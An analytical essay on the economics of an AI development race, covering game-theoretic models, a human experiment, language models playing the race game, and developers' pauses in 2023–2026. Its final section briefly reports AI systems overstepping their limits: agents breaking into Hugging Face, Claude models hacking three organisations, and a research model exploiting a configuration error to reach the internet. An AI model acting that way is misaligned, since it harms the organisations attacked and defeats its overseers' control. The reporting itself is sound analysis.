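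Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers that probability to 3.8 percent. The hurdle for racing developers falls to 1.7 percent, which is still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The contest accounts for roughly 1 percentage point of that 1.7 percent. κ is derived from the assumed research share and the assumed danger, so it is much smaller in this case. By Gan's formula, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the main case. People who think the danger is moderate can therefore explain why developers race without assuming a fierce winner-take-all contest.

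Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ gives a research share of 50 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, a month's delay at that share removes a hazard of 0.63 percent, but it would have to remove 0.75 percent to be worthwhile given discounting and the hazard externality alone. The developers would therefore exceed a 50 percent share even without a prize for speed. So at low risk the method cannot fit the assumed speed, but the developers still race.

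The method also fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of exposure is worse and delay is less attractive. With κ fixed at its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95 percent into research, the most the model allows.

The case for delay depends entirely on time producing safety knowledge. Without that, V is negative in the model at every research share, and developers would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule, because waiting would only prolong the exposure. If safety research is three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, racing developers again go to the 95 percent limit, and the probability of catastrophe is 89 percent. If safety research is a quarter more productive than Gan assumes, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent,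 but developers respond by putting 61 percent of their computing power into research, which raises the risk to 66 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to accept the assumption. A race shortens the time AI systems stay at any given level of capability, which leaves less time to study systems at that level and use them in safety research. They call racing a wager that people can control misaligned AI with less AI labour in total. But the most useful safety research may need more capable models, in which case months spent waiting at an early stage would teach researchers little. Gan's equations allow for this, but with the numbers he uses, safety knowledge grows at the same monthly rate from start to finish. The most important open question about his results is probably how productive those early months would be.

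### More firms, and racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Gan's model, adding developers raises the hurdle from 5.0 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Two developers would put 11 percent of their computing power into research, take about 28 months and face a 53 percent risk. Four would put in the maximum of 95 percent, take under 15 months and face an 81 percent risk.

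These figures assume that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own full share of danger, the contest part of the hurdle is largest with three developers and then shrinks, so each one may slow down when a fourth joins. Total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because they can then do more safety work as well.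 Restricting computing power could therefore make development more dangerous when there are few firms.

Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that a firm may also hold back to free-ride on the lessons from its rivals' experiments. This incentive to wait matters most when firms can survive a failure and learn from it, so it offers little reassurance if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe for everyone.

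Firms in a crowded market can end up racing for a prize with a negative expected value, as they do in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, whoever builds it. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 100. Otherwise, the winner gains 50 and the loser gains nothing.

| | Expected value to the firm |
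|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
| The firm builds it first | 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10 |
| A rival builds it first | −0.4 × 100 = −40 |

Winning is worth −10 to the firm, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going ahead, staying out is worth −40, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth −25. Joining would still be better if it made the race more dangerous, as long as the probability of catastrophe stayed below 52 percent.

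This helps explain why some executives warn about AI, build it as fast as they can, and ask governments to regulate it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want common rules out of self-interest, because a rule for everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up. An executive can therefore warn about AI and race to build it without contradiction, though this doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

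*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". Firms there invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and making the shared catastrophe worse does not stop them. This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk result, in which a leading firm holds back even if its rival never does. Much of the difference probably comes from what the firms compete for. Firms in the suicide region compete for a decisive strategic advantage, which a firm that waits may lose for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns profits throughout, and these rise with its own capability. A leader that pauses keeps those profits and can start again at any time. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier in this model, although racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as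 a firm can advance its capability.

### Better tools, same equilibrium

Suppose all three developers in Gan's main case adopt a decision tool that measures exactly how much danger a month's delay would remove and takes the rivals' speed as given. At a research share of 50 percent, each developer learns that a month's delay has a V of 8.3 percent, equal to its hurdle. Each has found its best response to the others, and none slows down.

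The tool would help developers who had underestimated the value of delay, since they would otherwise race even faster than 50 percent, but it would speed up those who had overestimated it. Removing these errors would not close the gap between 8.3 and 0.25 percent, which comes from the danger that each developer leaves out and the prize that each hopes to take from the others. In situations with two equilibria, one careful and one racing, the tool will confirm whichever one the developers are already in.

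If all three developers used a tool that counted the whole danger their own research adds for the industry, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even while they still competed for the prize. But each developer would be giving something up for its rivals' benefit, and could do better for itself by going back to the narrower calculation. One developer slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less, as Gan also found.

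### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to taking the other players' choices as given. In his 1983 columns for Scientific American, he argued that two players who reason in exactly the same way about the same situation will make the same decision. They can therefore only both race or both be cautious, and both players prefer mutual caution. A player who understands this should be cautious, even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Hofstadter called such reasoning *superrational*.

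The usual reply is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that racing yields 1 more in Table A whatever the rival has decided. Hofstadter would answer that the rival is following the same argument, which leaves both with 2 instead of 3. *Functional decision theory* develops a related idea, that an agent should choose as though it were deciding the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning takes place. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions the theory but sets it aside.

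The argument also holds when the developers are not perfect copies of each other. Suppose a developer believes that, whichever choice it makes, its rival will make the same one with probability m. In Table A, caution has an expected payoff of 3m + 1(1 − m) and racing has 2m + 4(1 − m), so caution is better if m is above 75 percent. In Table B, the threshold is 60 percent.

Even those figures are hard to reach. Hofstadter ran a prisoner's dilemma with 20 friends and acquaintances, each of whom made a single choice that applied against all the others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so two people picked at random from the group would have made the same choice only a little more than half the time.

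The three developers in Gan's model are identical, and if they were superrational, they would settle on the common rule's 0.06 percent research share without anyone imposing it. Real developers differ. Some are protecting a lead while others are trying to catch up, their executives disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and their frameworks lead to different choices when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Because they know they differ, each has reason to doubt that its own caution is evidence of anyone else's. Even if two companies ran the same decision tool on the same information and got the same answer, either could overrule it. They would need some other reason to expect the same choice from their rivals.

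## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

A developer that can't count on its rivals to reason as it does might still influence them by slowing down first. With one competitor now slower, the rivals could slow down too, carry on as before, or speed up to take advantage.

Tables A and B cover the first two of these reactions. The rival slows down in Table B and carries on in Table A. A rival that is already racing can't race harder in either table, because that requires a range of speeds to choose from, as developers have in Gan's model.

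### What a slow competitor changes for the others

A rival chooses the speed at which the gain from arriving slightly earlier just equals the cost of the added danger to itself. Another developer's restraint can affect this balance in several ways:

- A slow competitor is easier to beat, so a rival can take more care without losing its lead.
- The slow competitor gives up most of its chance at the prize. If the remaining rivals are now in a closer contest, each gains more from a month's head start.
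- Losing to a careful developer is less bad than losing to a reckless one, so a rival has less reason to hurry to prevent it.
- The industry is more likely to survive, which makes the prize worth more but also means that a rival has more to lose by being careless.

Economists call two parties' choices *strategic complements* if one party doing more of something makes the other want to do more of it too, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other want to do less. When one developer slows down, its rivals slow down too if restraint is a complement, but speed up and offset part of the slowdown if it is a substitute.

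### One careful developer out of three

Gan calculated what happens when one of the three developers in his model commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses to it and to each other. Before the commitment, all three have a research share of 50 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals stayed at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three made the same cut | Part of the common rule's risk reduction achieved |
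|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The third column follows from Gan's figures but isn't in his table. Each developer accounts for a third of the industry's total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its contribution almost disappears and H falls to about 0.94, which gives a probability of 61 percent.

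In the first row, the developer's own conduct lowers the risk by about 14 percentage points, and its rivals' reaction lowers it by about 4 more. With the milder cuts, the rivals' reaction lowers the risk by 1 or 2 points. Most of the benefit comes from having one fewer fast developer rather than from the example it sets.

The 27 percent figure depends partly on the unit of measurement. Removing some of the hazard changes the probability of catastrophe less when the hazard is high than when it is low. If the reduction is measured in hazard instead of probability, the single developer still achieves only about 41 percent of what the common rule would, despite having almost stopped its capability research.

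By Gan's formulas, the developer that slows down sees its chance of winning the prize fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though the industry is safer, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. The result resembles one-sided caution in Table A.

### Why the rivals slow only a little

In Gan's model, developers don't change their speed when a rival becomes safer. A developer's payoff is the probability that the industry survives multiplied by what the developer can expect to earn if it does. A safer rival raises the survival probability, which increases the value of winning and the loss from destroying everything in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out.

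At the start, each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, and a month's head start is worth 2.5 percent of its expected value. When one developer almost drops out, each remaining rival has nearly a one-in-two chance. A further month's head start is then worth about 2.3 percent, because the rival already expects so much that a small improvement in its odds matters less. The rival will therefore accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of about 7.5 percent, down from 8.25 percent, which is enough to cut its research share from 50 percent to 35 percent. The two rivals are still racing each other, and each threatens the other's business no less than before.

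With different payoffs, the rivals might speed up. Let Π be the prize and B the value of a developer's business without it, and let p be the developer's chance of winning. A month's head start increases its expected value by the fraction

κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

where κ is again the strength with which the market rewards a head start. The product p(1 − p) is largest at one half, so a rival whose chance rises from one third towards one half can move the odds more with each month gained. But the rival's expected value, B + Πp, rises as well. If the prize is small compared with the business, the expected value hardly changes and the closer contest makes speed more attractive. If the prize is large, the rise in expected value outweighs this.

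Suppose one developer delays by about nine months, so that its chance of winning drops to 20 percent and each rival's rises to 40 percent. With κ at Gan's value of 0.075, a month's head start is then worth the following to a rival:

| Size of the prize | Before the delay | After the delay | Rival's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the developer's business | 1.25% | 1.29% | Speed up slightly |
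| Three times the business | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slow down slightly |
| Nine times the business | 3.75% | 3.52% | Slow down |

Gan derives an exact condition for how rivals respond when one of N equally placed developers slows down slightly. They slow down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), speed up if it is smaller, and do not react if the two are equal. With two developers the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down when there are three developers, the prize has to be worth more than 3 times the business. With four developers it has to be worth more than 8 times as much, and with five more than 15 times. Rivals are therefore more likely to speed up in response when there are many developers, unless they are already going as fast as they can.

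Gan's main case, with three developers and a prize of 3 times the business, is exactly on the threshold because he assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. In this case, rivals ignore a very small cut and slow down somewhat after a large one. With a slightly smaller prize, they would speed up after a very small cut. Nobody has measured the ratio of prize to business for real AI companies, so the model cannot predict how they would react to a modest delay.

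The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a careful developer's safety research could help its rivals, because in the model that research benefits only the developer's own systems. A developer that used the time to produce safety methods and gave them away would make its rivals safer too. But they might use part of that safety to go faster, as Gan's racing developers do when safety research becomes more productive. Across the cases he calculated, going faster offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

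### A commitment that rivals follow

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all the companies may end up better off. Such a commitment is worthwhile only in some circumstances.

This result probably differs from Gan's because the two models treat danger differently. In Gan's model, every developer's systems endanger everyone throughout the takeoff, whoever wins. In Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s model, a firm that gives up speed has more resources left for safety, so its rivals should be less afraid of losing to it.

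In the previous section's invented example, winning was worth −10 to a firm and losing was worth −40. If the rival commits to enough safety work to reduce its own project's risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 percent, losing to it is also worth −10, so the firm no longer cares who wins and has no reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a competitor's restraint cannot have this effect, because arriving first doesn't protect a developer from the danger its rivals have already created.

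Speed and safety also compete in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and there restraint is a complement, meaning that one team's restraint encourages the other's. Bova and colleagues describe the opposite case in that model, where one firm's cut in safety encourages its competitors to cut theirs. In the earlier example, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability (μ = 1 and e = 1) race at a safety level of 0.5. If one team binds itself to complete safety, the other wins with probability 1 − s²/2 at safety level s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2). The second team therefore does best by raising its safety level from 0.5 to 0.82, where this payoff is highest.

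With three teams, one committed team still makes the others more careful, but much less so:

| | Two teams, both racing | Two teams, one completely safe | Three teams, all racing | Three teams, one completely safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level of each racing team | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Probability of disaster | 50% | 12% | 67% | 50% |
| Expected payoff of the careful team | 0.25 before committing | 0.33 | 0.11 before committing | 0.04 |
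| Expected payoff of each other team | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

With two teams, the commitment removes about three quarters of the danger and leaves both teams better off. With three, it removes only about a quarter, because the other two teams still compete with each other. The careful team loses two thirds of its expected payoff, while each of the others doubles its own. The share of the danger removed and the other teams' gains are close to Gan's results, even though his model describes danger differently, so the number of unrestrained rivals may matter as much as the source of the danger. But the restrained developer in Gan's model loses only about a fifth of its expected payoff.

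A commitment also has to be binding to produce the two-team result. Once the second team has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the first could raise its expected payoff from 0.33 to about 0.43 by lowering its safety to 0.70. A rival that expects this won't become as careful. The safety frameworks described earlier are weak commitments because a company can rewrite them several times in half a year.

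A competitor that is cautious by design might have a similar effect without making a promise. UChicago Harris reports that, in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, a government-sponsored AI project built to put safety before speed could lead private competitors to be more careful. But the project would also add a competitor, which makes the race riskier in their model, so its caution would have to reduce the risk by more than its entry increases it.

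### When the most reckless rival decides

Developers also differ in how much they want to win. In a model of such rivals by Polborn (2025), all of them choose the same level of dangerous activity in equilibrium. Whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. A cautious developer could then help the group settle on a lower level only if the most reckless rival had no reason to exceed it. Persuading the second most careful company to slow down would achieve nothing on its own.

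Polborn also finds that players are less reckless when there are more of them, but in his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms make the race more dangerous.

Some rivals may not react. A firm in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is already going as fast as it can, so it can't speed up to exploit a competitor's restraint, and it won't slow down as long as competitive pressure keeps it in that region. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, by contrast, argue that racing to AGI makes opponents more likely to race. If so, deciding to race has a drawback that its supporters overlook.

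### How people played an idealised AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested what people do, whereas theorists assume that rivals calculate their best response. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African. They received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more.

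Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had chosen. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end received 100 points, or both received 50 if they were tied.

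Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in 4 rounds out of 10 had a risk of 24 percent. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, and it never harmed the other player.

These rules give a player a strong incentive to exploit a careful opponent. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and it can expect about 99 points.

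The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and expected more caution where the risk was higher. They found practically no difference, with participants in both groups choosing Unsafe 56 percent of the time. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 percent. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they played the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

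The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Safe when their opponent had chosen Safe in the previous round. After an opponent's Unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a Safe one, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. For a player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe choice, that means an increase to between 65 and 70 percent.

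But some of this may not be a reaction to the opponent. If two people who both tend to play Unsafe are paired, each one's Unsafe choices will follow the other's even if neither pays attention to what the other does. The researchers' preplanned analysis accounted for each pair's general level of Unsafe play. It found that after a round in which a player had chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds of the player choosing Unsafe next by only about a third, and this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). It is therefore plausible that players respond in kind, but the effect is probably weaker than the larger figures suggest.

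The finding in the paper's title is less robust. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34 percent. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were further ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

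People may also have taken risks when they were behind because the game's rules rewarded it. A player who expected to lose had no setback to worry about and earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe. Participants who noticed this might have taken more risks even if they didn't fear losing. But in a real race, a company that is behind would still be exposed to a catastrophe, whether it or its rival caused it.

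If people who fall behind take more risk, unilateral restraint may also be hard to sustain. A careful player loses half a step in every round in which its opponent chooses Unsafe. Its caution may encourage the opponent to be careful, but the further it falls behind, the more reason it has to stop being careful itself.

The study has other substantial limits. The researchers found the two patterns after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. Earlier moves influence both players' later ones, which makes it hard to say that one choice caused the next. Even the fullest analysis explained little of the variation between choices. Participants played in pairs for about 20 minutes, for a few pounds, and answered to no board, investors or regulator.

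### Language models in the same race

Researchers already use language models in place of people in behavioural experiments, and this would be a cheap way to test many versions of a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models each play 30 races of the two-player game against copies of themselves. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

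| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, was between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but otherwise did not play much like people. People varied widely, and their games included all eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers identified across the whole data set. Most models kept to a few of these patterns. For example, 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones.

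The models also differed in what their choices depended on. For people, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice, with 48 percent of the total weight in a statistical model that used five features of the game. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, at 51 percent. For GPT-5-nano, the opponent's last move had only 4 percent of the weight, while the gap between the players had 44 percent. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so its apparent response to the opponent's moves (43 percent) was mostly a response to the risk.

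In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often players chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent when leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent when leading. Changing the described executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference to how often they chose Unsafe.

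It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the game and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs. When the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for the current round, the share of its choices that were Unsafe rose from 52 to 61 percent. The larger models may well do better, but a model's choices in such a game are evidence about that model and that prompt, and a poor guide to how a company's executives would react to a competitor's pause.

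The human results don't match simple theory either. The original experiment came with an evolutionary model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of the model's main version predicts 99 percent Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and 2 percent at the highest. People played Unsafe 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk and 56 percent at the other two. The original researchers could fit the human data better only by assuming that players hardly favoured the more profitable strategies and often switched at random.

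### Comparing the models with the experiments

With two competitors, most of this evidence suggests that when one developer slows down, the other also becomes more cautious, though none of it shows the rival fully matching the first developer's restraint. Gan's condition always holds when N is 2, the second team in Armstrong and colleagues' model becomes much safer, and people were somewhat more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had. The theoretical response shrinks quickly when a third competitor joins. The human experiment can't test whether people's responses shrink too, because everyone played in pairs.

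The sizes of the responses in Gan's model and in the experiment aren't comparable. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole race and know that the restrained developer will keep its word. Participants in the experiment saw each other's choices round by round, and playing Safe in one round didn't commit an opponent to playing it in the next. Risk in the experiment was also private, which removes the hazard externality, because neither player's caution or recklessness affected the other's safety.

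In a closer test of the theory, one player would have to choose Safe, the others would know this, and any player's setback would wipe out everyone's earnings. Comparing groups of two and three would show whether a third competitor weakens the response as much as the calculations suggest.

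## What happened when developers held back, 2023 to 2026

Real developers have come close to such a test several times since 2023. Each time, one of them slowed down or adopted a burdensome safeguard, and its rivals could see it. Economists call such an episode a *natural experiment*, because events rather than researchers change what one party does, and observers can compare how the others act before and after.

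These are poor experiments. A new model takes months to prepare, so a release in the weeks after a rival's pause mostly reflects decisions made before the pause. One alarming incident can lead two companies to slow down at the same time without either reacting to the other. Companies also choose what to disclose, and none has a reason to announce that it sped up because a competitor had stopped. Outsiders can easily date and compare policies and promises, but they see little of how fast a company is developing its next model.

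### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It included a promise to pause, which Anthropic later dropped. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By the end of 2025, SaferAI could grade the frameworks of twelve companies.

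Other developers may have been following Anthropic's example, but governments were also pressing them to publish safety frameworks. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks. California has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. Anthropic's example therefore better explains OpenAI's framework, which came out before the Seoul summit, than the frameworks of companies that published after signing. But governments may have thought of asking for frameworks partly because Anthropic had shown what one looked like, in which case Anthropic indirectly influenced the later frameworks too.

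Anthropic's rivals adopted the thresholds and tests in its policy, which were a fairly small burden. According to SaferAI's grading, hardly any of them copied its commitment to pause, which mattered most for the race and could have lost them their place in it.

### The pressure as insiders describe it

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 blamed competitive pressure, as described earlier, and added that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of AI deliberately. Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that going slower would give people much-needed time but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

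John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. An executive who would slow down if rivals did may wrongly assume that those rivals would never slow down. That mistake is harder to make when senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all signed the same statement.

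However, the signatures don't commit any company to anything. Employees would have reason to sign under the payoffs in either Table A or Table B. The tables differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals were holding back, and the statement doesn't cover that case.

Gao's remark is easier to check against events. Before the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

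### Pauses and delays in 2026

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave | What rivals did around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | February to June | Too dangerous for the public | Caught up to some extent, in Anthropic's view |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | Safety and security | Anthropic paused some training; Google reorganised to go faster |
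| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Safety and security | OpenAI paused some training; Google reorganised to go faster |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had reached the internet | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Anthropic and Google released more models |
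| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Higher standards of security and alignment | Google released a model; OpenAI proposed shared limits |

The Mythos delay was the longest. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. Rivals would have gained ground even if they had carried on as before, since a company that is five months ahead and waits for four ends up one month ahead. Amodei's estimate therefore suggests that rivals didn't slow down to match Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether they sped up. Withholding a release also differs from stopping development, because the company can keep using the model for its own research.

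The two summer pauses overlapped. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) for several weeks.

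Both companies had their own failures to deal with, so this was not necessarily one company matching the other's restraint. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. If companies follow that advice, an accident at one of them can slow the others down, but they would be responding to the accident rather than to the restraint that followed it.

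Google was trying to speed up during these same weeks. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 6 August 2026) reported that the company was concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters to speed up work on its Gemini models, after delays and the departure of some researchers.

### OpenAI's autumn pause and Google's new models

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The company resumed reinforcement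 learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days after OpenAI stopped. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*), one day before OpenAI resumed. Neither company could have developed a model in response to an 11-day pause, so the dates show at most that neither held back a finished model because OpenAI had stopped.

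Later releases could more plausibly have been reactions. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Google had released four new Gemini models by the end of that month, including the latest, Neon, in November. In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, attributed the faster pace to AI systems that help build their successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). He also said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026).

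Google therefore had reasons to hurry that were unrelated to OpenAI's pause. It had reorganised before the pause, and in July it had already raised its planned spending for the year from 190 to about 205 billion dollars. Its autumn releases are weak evidence that OpenAI's restraint made Google speed up, but somewhat better evidence that the restraint didn't make Google slow down, since Google's chief was still describing speed as the top priority two months later.

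OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, because a costly pause makes it look more responsible, but the claim is plausible. Kavukcuoglu said of Neon that people were willing to switch platforms when they saw one that worked better, although he gave no figures on how many had switched.

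### A promise that a rival matched within a day

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to using *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for its rivals and called on governments to require the same of them. Within a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development…* (2026).

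No other case shows such a quick and direct response to one developer's move. But both companies had already tried something similar, which made the promise easier to make. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had begun working inside Anthropic on 12 August, a month before the essay, according to Tech Trenches. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, also carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI had another reason to welcome outside assessors after the Hugging Face break-in, because it needed someone else to vouch for its repairs.

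Amodei's offer probably affected the timing and publicity more than the direction in which OpenAI was already moving. The publicity still has some value, because a company will find it more embarrassing to withdraw access it has publicly promised than to end a quiet pilot. The White House also took up the idea later that month, in a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.

Altman also agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to slow down, but neither promised to slow down alone. In his September essay, Amodei set out three steps, and Anthropic took only the first, embedded evaluators, by itself. The second step included limits on the speed of progress, and he said it would require coordination across the industry. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The events of September could therefore show whether evaluator access would spread, but not whether slower development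 would, because no company had offered that yet.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic came closer to such an offer on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Alignment* here means how well a model follows its users' intentions and adheres to human values.

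The company had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work for an indefinite period and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, Nolan reported. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it continued to update Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

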